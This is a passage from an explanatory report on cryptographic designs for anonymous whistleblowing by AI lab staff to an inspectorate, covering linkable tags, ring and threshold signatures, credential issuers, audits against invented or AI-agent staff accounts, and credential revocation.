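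An inspectorate could do the same with a published list of matters. If reporters wrote their own labels, someone could get a new tag by adding a space after "2026". If the inspectorate gave out labels privately, it could use one label for several matters to link a person's reports. The reporter's program should therefore accept only labels from the published list.

Different tags show that reports came from different people only if nobody has more than one credential. Someone who left the lab and came back might have two, and in the git-ring demonstration one person had three keys. Different tags also don't show that the reporters learned of the problem independently, since three testers might have heard the same rumour.

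### How a hashed work address exposes the reporter

A programmer who needs a tag might be tempted to hash the reporter's work address with the case number:

N = SHA-256("a.khan@examplelab.com, case 17")

This always gives the same tag for the same person and case. But the lab has a list of all 3,000 staff addresses, so it can add "case 17" to each one, compute the hashes and look for N. A laptop that hashes a million short strings per second would finish in three milliseconds. The zero-knowledge proof makes matters worse because it guarantees that the tag came from the reporter's real address, so the lab can be sure the match is correct.

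A deliberately slow hash doesn't solve the problem, because even if each guess took a full second, the lab would need only 50 minutes. Adding a random number doesn't help if the reporter publishes it, since the lab can include it in every guess. If the reporter keeps the number secret and can choose a new one each time, one person can make any number of tags. Using the permanent account number in a Google login token would stop the lab from guessing, but Google knows that account number, and so does every website where the employee has used "Sign in with Google".

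The tag needs a secret that stays the same for each person and that neither the employer nor the issuer knows. A BBS credential contains one, because the tester picks the secret m₁ and the issuer signs it without seeing it. The tester can publish h^m₁ as the tag and prove that the credential contains the same m₁. The lab couldn't compute the tags of all 3,000 employees to find a match, because it wouldn't know their secrets.

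In the issuing procedure described earlier, a named tester sends the issuer h₁^m₁. A future quantum computer could work out m₁ from this, compute the tester's tags and find them on old reports. To prevent this, the tester should instead send h₁^m₁·h₀^b, where h₀ is another public base and b is a random number that the tester keeps secret. Every possible m₁ fits that value for some b, so nobody can work out m₁ from the issuer's records. A quantum computer could still link one person's tags across different matters, but it couldn't use those records to identify that person.

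When a credential expires, the issuer must ensure that the new one contains the old secret, or the tester could report the same matter again under a new tag. The tester can prove in zero knowledge that the two secrets match. Someone who loses their phone and all backups will need a new secret, so the inspectorate may have to tolerate a few duplicates.

Email proofs contain no secret suitable for making a tag. An application could hash part of the email's text instead, but Londhe and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving mail server, which can read the text, may then be able to connect the tag to a user. They recommend encrypted email providers, although one of these, ProtonMail, alters message bodies, so only the headers can be proved. Encryption at the receiving end wouldn't help with an email sent from work, because the lab's own server handled the text first. The tag wouldn't prevent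 duplicates either, because it is tied to an email rather than a person, so a tester with 500 signed emails could make 500 tags.

### Several insiders behind one report

Instead of sending three reports, three testers could use a threshold ring signature to sign one together without showing which three they are.

One way to build it is to give each member a challenge, as in a Schnorr proof, and require all the challenges to fit a pattern. Suppose members 2 and 3 of the three-member ring want to prove that at least two members signed. They pick a challenge for member 1 in advance, say 6, and fake a proof to match. They then hash the report with everyone's commitments, and the hash is 4. The challenges have to lie on a straight line modulo 11, with the hash at position 0 and each member's challenge at that member's number. Here the line is 4 + 2x, so member 2 has to answer the challenge 8 and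 member 3 the challenge 10. They couldn't have known these numbers before making their commitments, so each needs a secret key to answer.

A lone signer would have to fix two challenges in advance, and with numbers of realistic size, those two would almost never fall on the same line as the hash. For a ring of n members and a threshold of t, the line becomes a curve of degree n − t.

In *Ring Signature Variants*, Hu, Luo and Vel built and measured a quantum-resistant threshold scheme. A signature by 20 members of a ring of 30 took 2.4 seconds and was 19 megabytes, too large for many email systems. Their linkable ring signature for 30 members, which isn't quantum-resistant, was 4,448 bytes. According to *A quick intro to ring signatures*, the proposals for several signers all carry additional risks, and nobody has used one in real life.

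The harder problem is finding co-signers. A tester who asks two colleagues to join has to trust both of them, and anyone who refuses still knows who asked. The logarithmic-size scheme by Haque, Krenn and colleagues lets people sign without exchanging messages, but they still have to agree on the text.

Linkable signatures achieve much the same result more simply. One tester sends a report, the inspectorate publishes a summary, and any colleague who can confirm it signs the summary with their own tag for the matter. Three different tags show that three ring members support it. The colleagues don't need to know who wrote the report or who else has signed, and they can join months later. However, the inspectorate has to publish enough detail for them to recognise the problem, and the lab will read the summary too.

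### Blocking a sender without naming them

If a tester floods the inspectorate with abuse about one matter, it can ignore further messages with that tag. The tester can start again in another matter, where their tag is different. Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, designed a system that can block such a person everywhere without linking their reports or learning who they are. For an inspectorate, it would work like this:

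1. Each tester's computer keeps a private record of whether they are banned and what reputation they have. A public board stores the record only in sealed form.
2. With each report, the tester's program sends the inspectorate a one-time ticket and notes the ticket in the private record.
3. If the report is abusive, the inspectorate posts its ticket on the board with an instruction such as "ban".
4. Before the next report, the program looks for its tickets on the board and carries out any instructions. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has checked recently, perhaps within 24 hours, and that the record doesn't contain a ban.

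Each time the record changes, the program reveals a serial number, called a nullifier, for the old version. This stops a banned tester from going back to a copy saved before the ban. Shih and colleagues report that a server checks a proof in under 4 milliseconds and a user makes one in less than a second. But the page for their program, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), warns that the code is full of security vulnerabilities and suitable only for performance tests.

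Other designs punish abuse by removing anonymity. In Fraser and Quaglia's *Report and Trace Ring Signatures*, a complaint about malicious behaviour can lead to the signer being identified, which carries much the same dangers as the opening keys discussed earlier. Fujisaki and Suzuki's *Traceable Ring Signature* describes a scheme that needs no complaint, because anyone who signs two different messages in the same matter reveals their identity. That might suit an election, but it would expose a whistleblower who sent a correction.

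A ban can help an employer identify a whistleblower even if it reveals no name. Suppose the inspectorate bans the author of one report and the lab hears about it. The lab could order all 40 testers to show that they can still use the system, and the one who can't would be the author. Shroyer also warns that a malicious moderator could ban honest users to shrink the group in which the remaining users hide.

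An inspectorate would do better to limit how often a troublesome sender can report than to ban them, partly because someone who sent a wrong report may later send a correct one. In the example application by Shih and colleagues, users with a good reputation can post about ten times a day and others about once. An inspectorate could set much lower limits, such as one report a week.

### Preventing replays and receiving replies

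Hashing the report into the proof stops anyone from attaching the proof to a different text, but they can still send the whole package again. A troublemaker could resubmit a 2026 report in 2028, after the lab had fixed the problem, and the inspectorate might open a new investigation. The proof should therefore cover

Hash(report, recipient, challenge, reply key)

The challenge is a random number that the inspectorate publishes, perhaps a new one each day. A proof that contains today's challenge can't have been made before today, and the inspectorate can keep a list of recent proofs to catch copies sent on the same day. Giving each visitor a different challenge would also prevent replays, but the server could then record which connection received which number, which it can't do if everyone downloads the same one.

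The reply key is the public half of a key pair that the reporter makes just for this report. The inspectorate encrypts its questions with that key and posts them on a public page. The reporter downloads the whole page, as anyone might, and decrypts the one message their secret key can open. If the proof didn't cover the reply key, someone who intercepted the report could replace that key with their own, read the inspectorate's questions and answer them as the reporter.

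The reporter can sign follow-up messages with the same secret key or with another made at the same time, so they don't have to prove their employment again. *A quick intro to ring signatures* suggests a simpler method, in which the reporter uses the first message to endorse a pseudonymous social media account and posts later messages from that account. Neither method prevents duplicates, because a reporter can make as many keys or accounts as they like.

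Using a new key for each report keeps the reports separate, but a secret key on the reporter's laptop is strong evidence of authorship, even if the report carries an ordinary ring signature. Replies to an inspector can also identify the reporter. An inspector might naturally ask "Were you at the Tuesday meeting?", but twelve well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of 3,000, and six are enough for the 40 testers, so inspectors should ask about the evidence rather than the reporter where they can.

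### Proofs that convince only their recipient

Anyone who obtains a report signed with an ordinary ring signature can check the signature. This helps a newspaper, but it also lets a thief who steals the inspectorate's files prove that the reports came from the lab's staff. A *designated-verifier proof* prevents this. The reporter proves the statement "I am one of the 40 testers, or I know the inspectorate's secret key". The inspectorate knows that it didn't make the proof, so it concludes that a tester did. Outsiders can't rule out that the inspectorate made it.

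A reporter can make a ring signature that convinces only the recipient by adding the recipient's public key to the ring. *Deniable Ring Signatures* (Reich, 2007) gives the example of an email signed by a ring of just the sender and the receiver.

The method fails if the recipient doesn't have a secret key of its own. *Deniable Ring Authentication* (Naor, 2002) describes a user who registers a copy of a corporation's public key. A ring of the two then contains the same key twice, so the corporation can't plausibly deny having signed. A dishonest inspectorate could do the same with a tester's key, so it should first have to prove that it knows the secret key matching the public key it publishes.

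Naor removes the need for the recipient to have a key at all. A tester would authenticate a report like this:

1. The reporter sends the report. The inspectorate picks a random number and encrypts it together with the report 40 times, once with each tester's public key.
2. The reporter decrypts their own copy and returns the number in sealed form.
3. The inspectorate reveals how it made all 40 encryptions, and the reporter checks that they contain the same number.
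4. The reporter unseals the number, and the inspectorate checks that it is correct.

Without the third step, the inspectorate could send each tester a different number and identify the reporter from the answer. The exchange proves nothing to outsiders afterwards, because the inspectorate knew the number from the start and could have written both sides of the conversation. But a lab manager who sat beside the inspector during the exchange and chose the random number would be convinced too.

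The method works with ordinary encryption keys, and a variant proves that a minimum number of members support the report. But the reporter has to exchange several messages with the inspectorate through an anonymous connection. Signal users have a related protection. *Comprehensive Deniability Analysis of Signal Handshake Protocols*, by Katsumata, Niot and colleagues, examines how far Signal's procedure for starting a conversation lets people deny having taken part, including in quantum-resistant versions that use ring signatures.

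Hu and colleagues offer a weaker alternative that encrypts the signed message so that only chosen recipients can check the signature. Any of those recipients can publish the decrypted message, after which anyone can check the signature.

Deniable proofs suit a regulator that will collect its own evidence, but they are no use to a journalist who wants readers to check the source. An international inspectorate might also regret using them, because it couldn't show a sceptical government that the report came from inside the lab.

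### Claiming a report later

A reporter may eventually want to give up anonymity. If the lab dismisses a tester six months after a report, the tester may need to prove authorship to get legal protection. The tester may also want to claim a reward or, if prosecutors later charge those involved in the misconduct, to show that they tried to stop it.

An ordinary ring signature may not let a whistleblower prove authorship later. In the earlier three-member example, member 2 could reveal the random number k = 4 as proof, but member 1 could claim just as convincingly to have used k = 0.

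With any kind of proof, a reporter can prepare to claim authorship later by hashing their name together with a 256-bit random number and putting the hash in the report. To claim the report, they reveal the name and number. But a dishonest reporter could use a colleague's name and later reveal it to frame the colleague as the author.

*It wasn't me! Repudiability and Unclaimability of Ring Signatures* (Park and Sealfon, 2019) closes this loophole with a *claimable ring signature*. The author signs the finished ring signature again with their own ordinary key and attaches the second signature in sealed form. They can unseal it years later to claim the report, and nobody can forge one in a colleague's name. The program derives all the random numbers it needs from the author's secret key, so the author has nothing extra to store. But a lab with that key could recompute the sealed value and identify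 the author. A separate random number, kept away from the key, would be safer, but an author who lost that number could no longer claim the report.

If whistleblowers can prove they wrote a report, their employer can press them to do so. It might offer an amnesty to whoever comes forward with proof, or require departing staff to hand over any proof in return for severance pay. The employer couldn't verify whether someone who claimed to have no proof was telling the truth.

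Park and Sealfon also define *unclaimable* signatures, for which any other ring member can claim authorship as convincingly as the real signer. The three-member example is unclaimable as long as the signer picks each random number separately. If the program generated them all from one stored seed, the real signer could reveal the seed to prove authorship, because a colleague couldn't find a seed that fitted the signature.

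### Letting colleagues deny a report

A *repudiable ring signature* lets members prove that they didn't sign a message. Linkable signatures already allow this. If the report's tag is 13, member 1 can reveal that their own tag is 4 and prove it comes from the same secret as their public key. But this also identifies member 1 as the author of any report with the tag 4. In Park and Sealfon's repudiable scheme, members avoid this by proving only that their values differ from those in the signature. Lin and Wang add a safeguard against forging someone else's denial.

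Denials would help the five innocent London testers when a sixth uses their keys to sign an accusation. But denials would also let the lab order all 40 testers to deny a report, as it could with Cheng and Guo's group signature. Even without an order, testers might clear themselves to protect their careers. If 34 did so, the reporter would be one of the remaining six, and the other five would have a strong reason to clear themselves too.

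The lab could also demand everyone's secret keys. Reich examines a ring signature scheme that tries to protect users from this by having them create public keys whose secret keys they don't know. Colleagues who had never planned to use the scheme would have ordinary keys and could hand over the secret ones, so the signer would stand out as the only person who couldn't. Reich therefore proposes keys that look the same whether or not their owner ever meant to sign anything.

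No scheme can both let innocent staff prove they didn't write a report and hide the author from an employer that has everyone's keys. Park and Sealfon show that a scheme hides the signer from someone with all the keys if and only if non-signers cannot prove they didn't sign. For reports about dangerous AI systems, protecting the author seems more important than letting colleagues clear themselves, especially if the ring is large enough that no colleague comes under much suspicion.

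An inspectorate that needs tags to detect duplicates can reduce the danger by keeping the tags confidential. Reporters could encrypt their tags so that only the inspectorate can read them, and the inspectorate could leave them out of anything it publishes or shows the lab. The lab could still order its testers to reveal their tags for the matter, but it could not match them to a report unless someone leaked the inspectorate's copy.

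## Who would issue the credentials

An inspectorate can count reporters by their tags only if each employee has exactly one credential and nobody else has any. Someone therefore has to decide who counts as an employee, and whoever signs the credentials could leave out real staff or add imaginary ones.

### The employer

The example lab knows who works there, which team they are on and which systems they can open, and it learns of changes the same day. If it issued BBS credentials, it would see who collected one and when, but it couldn't tell which credential a later proof came from. It could also sign credentials for any number of people who don't exist.

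The lab has a reason to refuse to issue the credentials, since they might mainly help its staff report it. It could also object that the credentials would help staff sell its secrets anonymously. The courts and employment law of the lab's own country are unlikely to require it to issue them.

Some employers already give staff digital credentials for other purposes. Microsoft Entra, a service that companies use to manage staff accounts, can use an employee's entry in the company directory to create a "Verified Employee" credential on their phone. Microsoft opened the credential service to all Entra customers, including those on the free plan, in May 2022. The credential is more like a digital staff badge than an anonymous credential. In *Issue Employee verifiable credentials using Entra Verified ID and ASP.NET Core*, the software developer damienbod (2023) lists fields that include the employee's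 name, photograph and a number for revoking the credential.

In 2023 Microsoft announced that millions of LinkedIn members would be able to verify their workplace with such a credential. LinkedIn now requires members who list recruiter or executive roles to verify their workplace, according to Help Net Security's *LinkedIn expands company verification, mandates workplace checks for certain roles*. Over 90 million members have verified something about themselves, though not necessarily their employer. TechRadar's *LinkedIn wants every user to be verified* reports that LinkedIn plans to let other websites use its identity and workplace checks.

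These credentials could help whistleblowers because they are so ordinary that nobody would suspect a tester who collected one for LinkedIn. They are JSON Web Tokens, and since February 2024 Microsoft's service has supported the kind of ECDSA signature that Frigo and shelat's proof system was designed for. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show which company signed the credential and hide everything else, but someone would first have to write the software and make it work with the phone app that holds the credential's secret key.

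### The company that runs the accounts

If the lab uses Google Workspace, Google knows which staff accounts are active. It may know much more, because customers can synchronise their Workspace directory with their personnel software in real time. But the lab controls what goes into the directory. If an administrator creates an account for a head of testing who doesn't exist, Google will sign valid login tokens for that account.

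Google could also forge a token for any customer's domain, since it holds the signing keys. It has a conflict of interest because it develops AI models. A login token adds no independent check for Google's own staff, since their employer is also the account provider. If staff at a competitor used the tokens, Google would be vouching for people who accuse its rival. It could invent ten testers at the example lab and have them report a hidden test result just before the lab released a new model. This is unlikely, because being found out would damage Google's reputation, but an inspectorate couldn't rule it out from the tokens. Microsoft has the same conflict of interest, since it also builds AI models.

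An account provider has little commercial reason to offer whistleblowing credentials, because its customer is the employer. The provider also gives the employer a log of the outside applications that staff sign in to. Google and Microsoft are American companies, so US courts could order them to hand over their own records.

### Payroll firms and tax authorities

Payroll records are better evidence that someone works at the lab, because it costs money to pay people. In the United States, the credit-reporting company Equifax runs The Work Number, a database of payroll data from more than 4.88 million employers. Employers update it every pay period, and it records each person's employer, job title, length of service and pay. According to *The Work Number*, a page by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, large payroll processors also supply data, and government agencies use the database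 to assess benefit claims and collect child support.

A payroll firm could turn an employee's record into an anonymous credential within seconds of a request. The job title on record would often be only "Member of Technical Staff", so the credential would be much better evidence of employment than of role. The firm could invent an employee, but a false credential would more likely result from the lab sending it a false record. The firm might refuse to issue credentials for fear of losing the employers who supply its data.

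The Work Number operates under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that allows access only for certain purposes. An employee's written instructions are enough, so a tester could authorise an inspectorate to look up their record. People can see who has requested their data over the past 24 months, which helps them catch snoopers. But a list that named an inspectorate could expose a tester whose employer asked to see it.

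A tax authority has similar information about employers and pay, but usually none about teams. It is harder to fool because a lab that invented staff would have to file false returns and pay tax on their wages. Most countries also have strict laws against disclosing tax records. But a tax authority is part of the government, which may have approved whatever the reporter wants to expose. Issuing credentials to whistleblowers would also be very different from the tax authority's usual work.

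### State identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is an app that stores identity data and credentials. Every EU member state must offer one by the end of 2026, and the largest online platforms must accept them by the end of 2027, according to Nieto in *Reflecting on POTENTIAL's results*, a presentation about one of the pilot projects. The scheme for certifying the wallets' security was still a draft in June 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *ENISA advances certification work for EU Digital Identity Wallets*.

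A wallet would give a verifier good evidence that the reporter is a real person but little evidence of where they work. EU law sets a minimum list of facts that issuers must be able to check against public records. As the eIDAS Semantic Task Force presents it, the list includes address, age, gender, civil status and professional qualifications, but not a person's current employer.

Employers and public agencies can add their own credentials to a wallet. EBSI's *Employment credentials* describes a European project in which companies issue certificates of past work for job applications. DC4EU, another European project, set out to test a digital version of the A1 certificate, which shows which country's social security system covers someone who works abroad. The paper version names the employer, so a digital one would be useful evidence, but most staff never need an A1 certificate. WE BUILD,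 a current EU pilot, concentrates on business credentials, such as proof that someone may represent a company. These would help a director prove their role but would not help a tester do the same.

The state would know who requested each identity credential, and it could create a fake person as easily as it creates papers for an undercover officer. Anonymity also conflicts with one of the wallets' purposes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) describes them as giving access to services "while ensuring accountability for transactions". Each wallet depends on one country's law. The example lab's six London testers are outside the EU, so they might not have a European wallet.

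### Unions, professional bodies and an inspectorate

A union could issue the credentials, and it has less reason than the employer to obstruct a whistleblower. But it usually relies on members to tell it where they work, perhaps by showing a payslip, and it may not hear when someone changes teams. If 300 of the lab's 3,000 staff belonged to the union, a proof based on a union credential would narrow the possible reporters from 3,000 to 300. It would also reveal the reporter's union membership, which European data protection law treats as sensitive information. A union in a pay dispute with the lab might have a motive to invent members, and even if it didn't, the lab could claim that it did.

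Professional bodies know even less about who works in AI. Doctors and lawyers need a licence, so somebody keeps a register of them, but anyone can test AI models without a licence or membership of a professional body.

An inspectorate could instead check each applicant's documents once and issue a credential itself. It would learn the applicant's name, as the open letters' organisers did, but couldn't connect that name to a later report. Since the applicant isn't anonymous at this stage, they can show the inspectorate a DKIM-signed email or a staff login without a zero-knowledge proof.

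The check should take place in person. Many remote checks rely on photographs of people holding identity documents, and *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper about proving online that one is human, warns that AI tools can fake such photographs. A meeting also lets an expert ask about the applicant's work, and the answers are better evidence of a tester's role than a job title.

Legal immunity usually protects an international body's files from national courts, but spies could still steal them. If only 12 of the 40 testers had visited the inspectorate, a stolen visitor list would narrow the suspects to those 12. The inspectorate might also turn people away to avoid offending the lab's government. It would have no reason to fool itself by inventing testers, but a sceptical government could accuse it of inventing them to justify an inspection.

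| Issuer | Evidence of employer | Evidence of role | Who could get a credential for an invented employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Strong | Strong | The employer |
| Account provider | Shows a staff account | Whatever the employer enters | The employer or the provider |
| Payroll firm | Strong | Job title | The employer, by reporting false pay, or the firm |
| Tax authority | Strong | Usually none | The state, or an employer that files false returns |
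| State identity wallet | None by itself | Qualifications | The state |
| Union | As good as members' documents | Often out of date | The union, or a skilled forger |
| Inspectorate | Good after a meeting | Good after an interview | The inspectorate, or a skilled forger |

### Giving everyone a credential

The lab is the only possible issuer that reliably knows who tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it has the most reason to stop those testers from proving their role. If credentials are voluntary, the lab can refuse to issue any, or issue them and watch who asks. If 5% of staff collect one, there is a 14% chance that a reporter who proves "I am a tester" is the only one of the 40 testers who could have made the proof.

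An international agreement could require each lab to let all covered staff collect a credential, including contractors and anyone else with access to the relevant systems. If 90% of staff did so, a whistleblower on the testing team would have about 35 colleagues who could have made the same proof. New employees could collect the credential with their badge on their first day, so holding one would not arouse suspicion.

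Universal enrolment also makes a refusal easier to detect. Under a voluntary scheme, a lab can turn down a troublesome tester by claiming a software problem, but if every tester is entitled to a credential, a missing one breaches the agreement. Inspectors could find the breach by asking a few randomly chosen staff to show that their credentials work. Employees would need to be able to collect the credential on their own phones, because a lab that required a company laptop could copy the credential's secret.

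Automatic enrolment would be safer than optional enrolment because a lab could discourage people from opting in. Crypto-Book, by Maheswaran and colleagues, already enrols people automatically, but the operator of a dishonest key server would know who had collected a key and could compare the time of collection with the time of a report.

The simplest version needs no special credentials. Someone suggested in an online discussion of AI whistleblowing that a lab could publish a list of its employees with a public key for each. Any employee could then report unsafe practices anonymously by signing with a ring signature or a similar proof, and anyone could count the keys to check that there weren't many more keys than employees.

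The proposal mentioned keys from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, because people who own its currency already have software to manage their keys. A new key would be better, because Ethereum's transactions are public and a list linking names to wallets would reveal employees' payments. Another participant doubted that people would take part unless some organisation actively wanted the system, because keeping keys safe is a nuisance. Nobody in the discussion named such an organisation.

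Like a published ring, the list would expose its members' names and perhaps their roles. The lab could instead publish only the keys and roles, and give the full list to an inspectorate in confidence. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspectorate to check that each key belonged to a real person. Either way, employees should generate their own keys so that the lab can't sign as them.

### Dividing the power to issue

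An agreement might not be enough if a lab's government lets the lab ignore the rules. The remaining option is for several bodies to issue credentials, so that a whistleblower doesn't depend on any one of them.

They could do this separately, each with its own key. But a proof would then normally reveal which body had signed, and would hide the reporter only among people with credentials from that body. Someone with credentials from three issuers might also send three reports in one matter, each with a different tag. *Personhood credentials* recommends several issuers that each give a person at most one credential, because this leaves people a choice while limiting how many false identities anyone can run. An inspectorate that counts reporters needs a stricter limit than a social network, which can tolerate three accounts per person.

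In *threshold issuing*, the bodies instead share one signing key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to create a credential. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out that this also keeps the system running when some issuers are unavailable. Sonnino, Al-Bassam and colleagues (2018), in *Coconut*, designed such a system for credentials that the holder can show many times without anyone linking the uses. A tester would get one in three steps:

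1. The tester sends the same application to several issuers. It contains their role and, in encrypted form, a secret that only they know.
2. Each issuer checks the application and returns a partial credential made with its share of the key.
3. The tester combines enough partial credentials into a complete one.

In a small example, the issuers are the lab, a tax authority and an inspectorate, and any two of them can issue a credential. Calculations are again modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11. The complete signing key is the pair (4, 3), but no issuer has it. The lab's share is (7, 4), the tax authority's is (10, 5) and the inspectorate's is (2, 6). In each position, the three numbers lie on a straight line modulo 11 that starts from the complete key's number in that position, as with the shared opening key for group signatures.

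The code for "tester" is 2. The application determines a base, here 3, that all issuers use. The lab computes 7 + 4·2 = 15, which reduces to 4, and returns 3⁴ mod 23 = 12. The tax authority computes 10 + 5·2 = 20, which reduces to 9, and returns 3⁹ mod 23 = 18. The tester squares the first number and divides by the second, which gives 8. Someone with the complete key would get the same result by computing 4 + 3·2 = 10 and then 3¹⁰ mod 23 = 8.

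If the lab refuses, the tester can go to the tax authority and the inspectorate. Their two partial credentials also combine to give 8, so nobody can tell from the credential that the lab wasn't involved. No single issuer can create or block a credential. The real scheme protects the tester's secret just as blind BBS signatures do, and even if every issuer colluded, they couldn't match a proof to an application.

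The threshold determines how many dishonest issuers the system can tolerate. If t of n issuers must cooperate to issue a credential, then t of them can give one to a fake employee, and n − t + 1 can block a real employee by refusing. With five issuers and a threshold of three, it takes three to do either. Raising the threshold to four makes it harder to credential a fake employee but lets any two issuers block a real one. Crypto-Book requires every server to cooperate, which gives the best protection against forged keys but lets a single server shut out anyone.

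Sharing the key among issuers adds little delay. Sonnino and colleagues measured a delay of about 600 milliseconds when a user combined partial credentials from ten issuers around the world, and checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. The complete credential is the same size however many issuers there are. Adding or removing an issuer normally requires new keys, so an inspectorate would want to choose the group carefully at the start.

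Threshold issuing divides the power to sign, but it doesn't give the issuers more information. If all five check applicants against a staff list that the lab sends them, the lab still decides who gets a credential. They need their own sources, such as tax records and interviews. Even then, a tester who bypasses the lab is relying on bodies that know less about roles than the lab does. If a tax authority and a union signed the claim "tester" based on a payslip, the credential would prove little more than employment. An inspectorate should therefore be one of the issuers and interview applicants whom the lab has refused. The other issuers should certify a role only after someone competent has checked it.

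Every issuer learns who applied, so each additional issuer is another place the names could leak from. This matters much less if all the lab's staff are enrolled, because the names then only show who works there.

### Invented employees

A lab that expects accusations might prefer to bury them among false reports. In the earlier example, six of the ten staff reports with proofs were accurate. If the lab invented enough testers to send 100 false alarms, the accurate share would fall from 60% to about 5%, close to the 4% that the inspectors faced without proofs. *Personhood credentials* cites a similar case, a 2017 US public consultation on internet regulation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots.

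Invented staff could also be used to send false reassurance, like the 200 forged emails in the earlier example. A host government might invent a few employees on paper to learn what the inspectorate knows from the follow-up questions inspectors send to people who report. Because tags only limit each person to one identity per matter, a lab could still get more identities by inventing more people.

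Inspectors could audit the issuer's list of names for invented staff by comparing it with tax records and building access logs and meeting a random sample of the people on it. This doesn't endanger whistleblowers, because the list shows who has a credential, not who has used one. Suppose the lab adds ten imaginary testers to its 40 real ones. If inspectors pick 20 of the 50 to meet, they have a 99.7% chance of picking at least one who doesn't exist. If the lab instead hides ten imaginary people among its 3,000 staff, a sample of 50 has only about a 15% chance of including one. Audits therefore work best for small teams, whose reports also carry the most weight.

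A cap on the number of credentials is easier to enforce. An inspectorate could allow the lab 40 for its testing team and refuse to recognise more until it had confirmed that the team had grown. With only a cap, the lab could still credential invented testers by taking credentials away from real ones. The cap is much stronger when combined with universal enrolment. If 40 real testers are each entitled to one of the 40 credentials, every invented tester leaves a real one without a credential and with a reason to complain.

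The cap should apply to the number of credentials valid at any one time. A cap on the number issued each year would have to allow for staff turnover. If 10% of staff left each year, the lab would need about 300 extra credentials, and it could assign some of these to people who don't exist.

Neither method helps if the lab can issue credentials in secret. A public log would prevent this. The issuer would have to add an entry for each credential, and reporters would prove in zero knowledge that theirs was in the log. Anyone could count the entries and notice if 60 new testers appeared the week before an inspection. Each entry should be a hash of the credential and a long random number, because names hashed without one are easy to guess. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already publish them in similar logs.

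A log makes audits and caps enforceable, but it can't replace them because it can't show that an entry belongs to a real person. An inspectorate with a small budget would do best to start with audits of the few teams whose reports matter most. A determined government could still defeat these audits by supplying actors with real tax records, but it would need such an actor for every invented tester the inspectors asked to meet.

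### AI agents with staff accounts

A lab can have staff accounts with no human behind them without inventing people, because companies now give accounts to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Microsoft's *Agent 365* lists the company's system for managing these agents as generally available from 1 May 2026. An agent in that system can have its own mailbox and a place in the organisation chart. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* explains that these agents receive login tokens of the "user" type, as human staff do.

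Such an agent could pass several of the checks described earlier. Email from its mailbox would normally carry the lab's DKIM signature, and it could use a personal account to send itself a verification code or a grocery list. A lab could therefore use hundreds of agents to send false reassurance without inventing any employees.

Microsoft labels AI agents' accounts as such in the customer's directory, which an outside verifier can't see. Google announced in April 2026 that customers could give each agent a unique cryptographic identity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Account providers could put a signed "human" or "agent" label in every login token, and a zero-knowledge proof could reveal only the label.

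The label would still be unreliable, because an agent doesn't always use its own account. Microsoft also lets an agent act on behalf of an employee, with that employee's permissions, and an agent that operates someone's browser can use any account that person is signed in to. In both cases the token would correctly label the account as a human's, even though an agent was using it.

It is therefore better to check for a human when issuing the credential than when verifying a report. *Personhood credentials* suggests requiring evidence that depends on an in-person meeting at some point, so that nobody can send an AI system to collect the credential. A passport would meet this requirement. Employers in many countries already check identity documents when they hire someone, so a lab could issue the credential then, and inspectors could confirm this in their audits.

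An employee can still lend the credential to an agent afterwards. The paper predicts that businesses will emerge in which people pass online checks and then hand their accounts to AI systems, unless each person can open only a few accounts. Tags impose a similar limit here, because an agent with one tester's credential can appear as only one tester in each matter. Keeping the secret in a phone's security chip and requiring a fingerprint for each proof would make lending less convenient. But none of these measures would stop a tester from asking an AI system to write a report and then approving the proof with their own fingerprint.

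## How employers or states could revoke credentials or trace reporters

Staff lose phones, change teams and resign, so an issuer needs *revocation*, a way to stop a credential from working before it expires. Revocation is harder for anonymous credentials than for staff badges, because the verifier doesn't know whose credential to look up. In *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials*, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2002) recall that it had seemed impossible for anonymous users, since a verifier who can tell valid holders from revoked ones appears to learn something about who they are, and they present an efficient way to do it. A company could also use revocation to disable the credential of someone it suspects of whistleblowing.

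### Four ways to revoke a credential

An issuer can make credentials that last only a day or a week and stop renewing them when someone leaves. The holder proves that the credential hasn't expired, so nobody has to check a revocation list. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya objected that reissuing everyone's certificate daily was inefficient and that the issuer couldn't revoke anyone between renewals. The inefficiency matters little now, because a server could sign 3,000 BBS credentials in a few seconds. The bigger problem for a reporter is that the lab can silence them by not renewing their credential. If it begins to suspect a tester on Monday, it can let their one-day credential expire by Tuesday and blame a faulty server.

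A *status list* lets credentials last longer. Each credential has a number, and the issuer publishes a file with one bit per number, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. For 3,000 staff, the file is 375 bytes. With an ordinary digital badge, the holder shows the number and the verifier looks it up, but the lab could use that number to identify a reporter.

An anonymous holder therefore has to hide the number. The issuer can re-sign every valid number each day and publish the signatures in one file, which takes up about 240 kilobytes with BBS. The reporter then proves in zero knowledge that the file contains a signature on the number in their credential. Their program should download the whole file, because requesting a single entry would reveal whose status it was checking.

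Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *accumulator* compresses the whole list of valid credentials into one number. In a small example modulo 77, the starting value is 4 and three testers' credentials contain the primes 7, 11 and 13. The accumulator is 4^(7·11·13) mod 77 = 37. Each tester also has a *witness*, which is the same calculation without their own prime. The first tester's witness is 4^(11·13) mod 77 = 9, and raising it to their prime gives the accumulator, since 9⁷ mod 77 = 37. The tester keeps 7 and 9 secret and proves in zero knowledge that they know a prime and a witness that produce the accumulator in this way.

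To revoke the third tester, the issuer uses the secret factors of 77 to remove 13 from the exponent, which changes the accumulator to 4^(7·11) mod 77 = 16. The first tester can update their witness using only public information. Because 2·7 − 13 = 1, the new witness is 16² divided by the old witness, 9, modulo 77. This gives 37, and 37⁷ mod 77 = 16 as required. The third tester can't do this because the removed prime is their own, and no two multiples of 13 differ by 1. With numbers of realistic size, finding a witness for a removed prime is impractical without the secret factors.

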